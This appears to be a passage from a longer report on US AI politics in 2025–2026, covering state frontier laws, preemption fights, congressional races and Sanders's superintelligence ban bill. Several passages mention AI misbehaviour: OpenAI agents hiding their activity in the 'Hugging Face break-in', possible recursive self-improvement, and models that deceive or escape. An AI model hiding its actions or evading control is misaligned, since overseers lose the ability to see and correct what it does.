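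Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. The order did not cancel any state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York rules remained fully in force, since any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court.

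The industry argues for a single national standard mainly on grounds of cost and speed. A model is the same product in every state, so a developer facing fifty sets of rules must either follow the strictest or pay lawyers to reconcile them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state mandates (Thierer, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*). In his order, Trump added that state laws hampered the country in its race with its adversaries.

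Democrats have replied that there is no national standard to replace state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California and a leading advocate of preemption, in effect conceded that federal rules should come first. He told a conference in March 2025 that Congress had to establish those rules first and "then we need to pass preemption" (Tech Brew (2025)). The moratorium would have preempted state laws without establishing federal rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, still wanted Congress to act after the moratorium's defeat, according to the Insights Association's *Setting Regulatory Guardrails for AI*. The parties disagree less about whether federal rules would be useful than about what happens before they exist and whether states may go further afterwards.

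The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak for frontier models, because Hochul's amendments brought New York's law so close to California's that a company can use almost the same framework and transparency report in both states. It is stronger against the many state laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots, which differ more and reach far smaller companies. On the race with China, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* noted that the White House adviser David Sacks, who likely wrote a draft of Trump's order, had also pushed to let American companies sell advanced AI chips to China. That shows one official was inconsistent, but it does not answer the argument about China.

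By December 2026 the politics had shifted a good deal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which would preempt stronger state laws.

### New York's 12th district

Bores ran for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. The district was so Democratic that the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose the next member. In November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It had opposed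 the original RAISE Act and accepted the amended one, but kept campaigning against Bores.

The former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs Public First, which was founded to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson told Brown and colleagues that it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations, so Anthropic gave about two-fifths of the $50 million total.

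By 17 June, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through its affiliate Think Big. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him, including over $6 million from Public First. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million more. Including that pledge, the two sides' combined total was about $21 million. On primary day, six days later, Leading the Future estimated that five super PACs had spent $21 million for Bores alone, according to Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Adding Leading the Future's own $7.6 million would bring the total to nearly $29 million, though this relies on an estimate from his opponents. On either count, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by between 1.8 and 2.8 to one.

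Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other politicians from regulating AI, but his rivals could now say that he depended on AI money himself. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Carson instead called it a fight between two philosophical movements, each with wealthy supporters.

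Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, beat Bores. With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher led 39.1% to 35%, a margin of 4,284 votes (Strauss (2026), in *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*).

The result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, and Carson said before the primary, "We win either way." Lasher's political support also helps explain the result. He had worked for Nadler, Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and all three backed him. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) also lists many of the district's influential Democratic clubs among his supporters.

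The result is also weak evidence of whether the attack ads worked. The four-point gap is small enough that $7.6 million of attack ads might have caused it. But the ads also made Bores nationally known and brought in donors such as Larsen, who said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

Other state legislators might draw a lesson from Bores's race that is less comforting for supporters of regulation. Writing an AI safety bill can bring millions of dollars in attack spending, and a candidate without his national profile cannot count on others to spend as much in support.

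Since his defeat, Bores has tried to influence his party's position on AI. In September, Gioino (2026) reported in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that Bores wanted Democrats to agree on the issue and thought even the questions people were asking about it were still "up for grabs".

### Wiener's victory in San Francisco

In November, Wiener faced another Democrat, the San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan to succeed her, but Wiener won (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). As in New York, both leading candidates wanted AI rules. According to Miller's *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (2026), they argued over who would regulate the industry more aggressively.

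Chan raised more than Wiener from July through September, but Wiener still led by $3 million overall (Gilman and Zhou (2026), in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*). Public First Action, a nonprofit in Carson's network with substantial funding from Anthropic, then put millions more into supporting him (Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). At a debate in October, Chan questioned whether Wiener could be independent of an industry that was helping to elect him, and Wiener pointed to the laws he had written (Zhou (2026), in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, from the Phoenix Project, a local group hostile to tech money in city politics, blamed Wiener's wealthy technology donors for the closeness of the race.

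Wiener answered the criticism again in an interview with MIT Technology Review hours after he won. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the interview and put Public First Action's support at more than $3 million. Wiener said he had earned the group's backing by getting AI regulation passed before any other American lawmaker. That claim is too broad, since Newsom alone had signed more than a dozen AI bills before SB 53, but it is fair if he meant frontier safety. He also introduced SB 1047 two years before Anthropic gave Public First its $20 million, so the money cannot explain why he took up the subject.

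It could still affect what Wiener does next, which was Chan's real point. The best evidence against that is his programme, which now includes blocking recursive self-improvement. In the same interview he called a new report on Anthropic "very concerning". The evaluator METR had published it the day before, and many readers took it to show that the company had reached recursive self-improvement.

### What Wiener wants from Congress

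Wiener set out his demands on 3 December 2026 at an event held by the news site Axios. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that he wants Congress to act within its first 100 days and to:

- block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do;
- cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and steer computing towards consumer products and safety research;
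- create "a real regulator".

He had told MIT Technology Review that he also wanted whistleblower protections, testing and auditing requirements, and a kill switch. He pointed to a proposal for the regulator by Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. He opposes broad preemption of state laws, arguing that states serve as laboratories for policy.

Two items on this list, audits and a shutdown capability, were in SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected. The block and the cap go further than anything Wiener proposed in California. SB 53 lets a company train a model of any size and use it internally to build the next one, provided that it publishes a framework and sends the state summaries of the risks. Those requirements begin at 10^26 operations. A cap would make computing above a set amount illegal, regardless of what the company published.

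Both ideas would be hard to write into a statute. Taken literally, a block on recursive self-improvement would cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant to fix a training script, so Congress would have to decide how much AI help to allow. A cap on research would need inspectors who could tell research from ordinary service, which is difficult because the same chips do both and a company can train its next model on data that its current one produces for customers. Companies would also object that foreign developers faced no such limit. Wiener responds to objections of this kind by stressing urgency, and he told the Axios audience that Congress could not spend "a year or two" working out what to do.

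Wiener will have limited power in Congress. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, pointed out that he arrives as a freshman and that writing the first major state AI safety law does not guarantee him influence in Washington. Wiener hopes for a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. He described himself as only "cautiously optimistic", partly because Trump has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax". To become law, any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

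## Bernie Sanders and congressional Democrats: civil rights, jobs and catastrophe

Bernie Sanders, the 85-year-old senator from Vermont, is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, so he counts towards their majority and gets his committee seats through them. He started with jobs, rather than with catastrophic risk as Wiener did. In less than a year he went from a report on layoffs to a bill that would outlaw superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human cognitive ability.

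### Jobs, data centres and a wealth fund

In October 2025 Sanders's staff on the Senate labour committee published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff got this figure by giving ChatGPT federal descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and asking what share of the jobs the technology could replace. ChatGPT's estimate for fast-food and counter workers was 89%.

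This is a bad way to make a forecast. ChatGPT's guesses have no track record, and a second run could give a different total. Even an accurate list of the tasks AI can do would not be enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs, because employers also have to find the technology cheap and reliable enough, and some will hire people for new work. The staff's proposals, which included a 32-hour week without loss of pay and seats for workers on company boards, depended less on the estimate.

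That December Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to impose one until Congress had passed AI safeguards. The cause also attracted people on the right, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A moratorium would be fairly easy to enforce, since a large data centre is hard to hide. But it would only slow the growth of computing power, and companies could still train whatever models they chose in their existing data centres.

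In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), he wanted the government to hold 50% of each major company and have equal representation on its board, so that it could block decisions that hurt the public. The fund could pay dividends, as Alaska does from its oil and mining revenue, or help pay for Medicare and education. Sanders argued that the public had earned a share because companies had built AI from people's writing, art and social media posts. The same month, Trump said he was interested in giving Americans "pieces" of the companies.

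Sanders's wealth fund would give the government a financial reason to oppose the pause he proposed next. If the government owned half of OpenAI, it would earn more when OpenAI sold more AI, and Congress would find it harder to vote for a pause if the dividends were paying for Medicare. Norway, one of Sanders's models for the fund, still drills for the oil that financed its own.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

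Sanders announced the proposed ban on 3 September 2026. Walker called him the first prominent American politician to demand one. Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents had tried to hide what they were doing. He argued that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of the technology, it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

Sanders unveiled the bill on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways and would ban any system that meets either definition. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan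 and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would then work as follows:

1. Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. This ban is permanent.
2. Companies must pause the development of advanced AI below that level.
3. Congress creates a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, to write safety rules. The pause ends when the department is running and its rules and review procedures are in place.
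4. After that, a company must submit its plans before it develops an advanced system and get the department's approval before it releases the system to the public. The department monitors frontier models throughout, and supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
5. A person who violates the ban or the pause faces up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company faces the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

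The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar's examples were a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

These definitions refer to what a system can do, so they avoid the weakness of compute thresholds, but they may cover far more than the sponsors intend. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks meets the first definition, so the ban could apply to products already on sale. Many existing models can also deceive people if someone asks them to. Casar said the bill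 would not pause all AI, but Congress would need to make the text much narrower for that to be true.

The pause could also last too long or end too soon. Biden's Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule, and a new department would have to hire its staff first. Trump would choose its first secretary, who could end the pause early by writing weak rules.

### China and the votes in Congress

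Opponents of a pause argue that China would keep developing AI while American companies stopped. Trump told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". In an interview reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do this again. The bill would make it official American policy to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence, and would support them with export controls.

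The comparison supports Sanders on one point, that bitter rivals can agree to limit a weapon that threatens them both. But the treaty Reagan signed in 1987 removed missiles on both sides, and each country sent inspectors to the other, whereas Sanders would pause American development before China had agreed to anything. Richard Nixon did go first when he gave up biological weapons in 1969. Most of the world signed a ban within a few years, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge programme. An AI treaty would therefore need inspections, which would be easier for large data centres than for improvements in software. Ro Khanna asked for "basic inspections and safety standards" in an agreement with China. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that also wants a verifiable deal, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban.

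Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If its builder could, a country that stopped alone would be taking an enormous risk. If nobody could, winning the race would be no better than losing it, and the United States would gain from stopping even if China did not, though it would be safe only if China stopped too. Sanders believes nobody could control one, while Trump's remarks make sense only if its builder could.

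The objection that the bill cannot pass is stronger, at least until 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) put the Democrats' new total at no more than 56 in a letter to colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 67, so even a united party would need at least 11 Republicans. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if everyone votes. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker by 251 to 11. That vote suggests they have about 262 members and would need roughly 30 Republicans. Sanders's tax on AI stock might avoid the 60-vote rule by going into a budget bill, but a ban could not easily do that because Senate rules keep most non-budget provisions out of such bills.

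A bill that cannot pass may still change what other politicians will support. On 7 December Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst who is not an ally of the party's left, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data centre construction (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Sanders had been nearly alone three months earlier, though Slotkin's position had several possible causes, including a run of alarming news in November.

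### A bill for each framing

Democrats in Congress have backed separate bills on civil rights, jobs and catastrophic risk, and each leaves out most of what worries supporters of the other two.

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote the AI Civil Rights Act, which would forbid companies to use algorithms that discriminate in important decisions such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. Companies would need independent audits of these systems before and after deployment, and people harmed by one could sue. These requirements go well beyond the civil-rights provisions of Biden's order. The bill would not protect workers whose employer replaced their whole department with AI without discriminating against anyone. It also would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because that doesn't involve a decision about something like employment, lending or health care.

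Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. This data would be much better evidence than ChatGPT's answers. But the bill would not prevent layoffs or pay for retraining, and employers could attribute job cuts to a weak economy instead. The data would also leave out harm to people who keep their jobs, such as lower pay or constant monitoring.

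Khanna has proposed a federal regulator for catastrophic risk, the idea Wiener endorsed after his election. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts describes the powers she wants the government to have. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026, and she is now rewriting it. Under the new version, independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents, and the government could order specific fixes or pause a model. Reporting near misses would close the gap that let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported in California. The bill would not cover discrimination, layoffs, or dangerous models from small companies.

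In June, Trahan and Obernolte had published a broader draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed it for that reason, so supporters of all three framings again united against preemption. Roll Call reported that a commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu also rejected the draft.

### The argument on the left

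Some on the left think Democrats have been talked into the wrong fight. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect on 15 September, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that the party was in a "mass panic". A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. Wimbish and Dayen suspected a financial motive, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money very quickly and might want a break from competition. They described the companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization" and asked why Congress did not simply use existing laws.

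They are right to worry about a cartel. If three companies agree on how fast to develop a product, they limit competition, and antitrust law already covers that. But that is a reason for the government to set the pace, as Sanders wants. Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, shares the suspicion but uses it to argue against strict rules. He said the companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

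A financial motive also doesn't explain some of the evidence well. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Sanders's bill, which would hurt their employers far more than a voluntary slowdown. Groups with a long record of fighting large companies also took the danger seriously. The day after the Prospect's article, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a letter to the Senate signed by Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports, among others. The letter described the risks from advanced AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and asked for mandatory government standards because companies could not be trusted to write their own.

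Existing law is more useful after a disaster than before one. Victims can sue for negligence, and prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. But no general federal statute requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it or to report that a model has escaped. Trahan argues for new rules on these grounds, and adds that the public wants to know who is responsible when an AI agent acts on its own and hurts someone.

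She is less convincing on China. She says California has "debunked" the claim that regulation would make America lose its lead, because the state has had a frontier AI law since January and is still home to many of the top companies. But SB 53 is a disclosure law, so its record is little evidence of how pausing a model would affect that lead.

The argument changed again in November, when Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected several senators' reactions. Mark Kelly of Arizona compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for independent examiners inside the companies. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that "inaction is not an option". Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay the subject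 until the next year. The senators were relying on anonymous accounts of internal debates, and some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed. Still, the Prospect's suspicion applies less easily to anonymous staff than to a chief executive who publishes an essay.

### What Democrats plan for 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced models, clarify when companies are liable for harm caused by AI, and protect households from electricity costs linked to data centres, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trahan is working on the testing and liability measures. Lieu already has a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require the most powerful systems to have a kill switch, which the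 Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

The party's leaders have different priorities. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, named electricity costs as a priority. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 for concentrating on hypothetical catastrophes, wants to chair the House Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. But in October she and other senior House Democrats asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report cases in which their AI had done things its designers did not intend. This request is much closer to Wiener's concerns than her 2024 letter was.

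Senate Democrats also disagree about who should write the laws. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested the same in his 19 November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader, and also asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen responded by proposing a joint committee of both houses, mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). The Center for American Progress also prefers a joint committee, mainly because of the danger of automated AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

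A joint committee could keep the two houses from holding the same hearings. But most joint committees can investigate but not send bills to the floor, so unless Democrats gave this one more power, its proposals would still have to go through the existing committees. A Senate select committee might have the same limit. Schatz's complaint about delay applies to any plan that starts by creating a committee.

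In the House, 26 members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November to propose bills and arrange briefings after serious incidents. Seven are Republicans, including Moran, one of the caucus's three chairs (Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Democrats would need about four times as many Republicans to override a veto. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James told Reuters that a crisis could bring in more Republicans, and that Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year.

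### Voters and the 2028 candidates

Voters of both parties are uneasy about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. More recent polls have also found concern, though most covered different questions. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre, 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day found that 42% of registered voters considered limiting the construction of AI data centres very important or their most important issue.

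Trahan treats the local votes against data centres in November as a demand for rules on AI. The votes show that people don't want data centres near them or higher electricity bills, but people can object to both without having thought about superintelligence. A Reuters poll in October is better evidence for her case. Most voters said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

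Democrats likely to run for president in 2028 are paying attention to AI. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it on 22 September, a few days after Newsom signed his executive order. Moore told Axios in November that voters hate the technology because they fear losing control. Ocasio-Cortez, whom Stokel-Walker lists among the leading possible candidates, is best known on AI for the data centre moratorium she proposed with Sanders, which appeals to people worried about jobs and bills as well as those who want AI development to slow down. Mills suggested watching whether Democrats in the primary campaign propose limits on developing AI, as Sanders and Slotkin already have, or only on releasing it.
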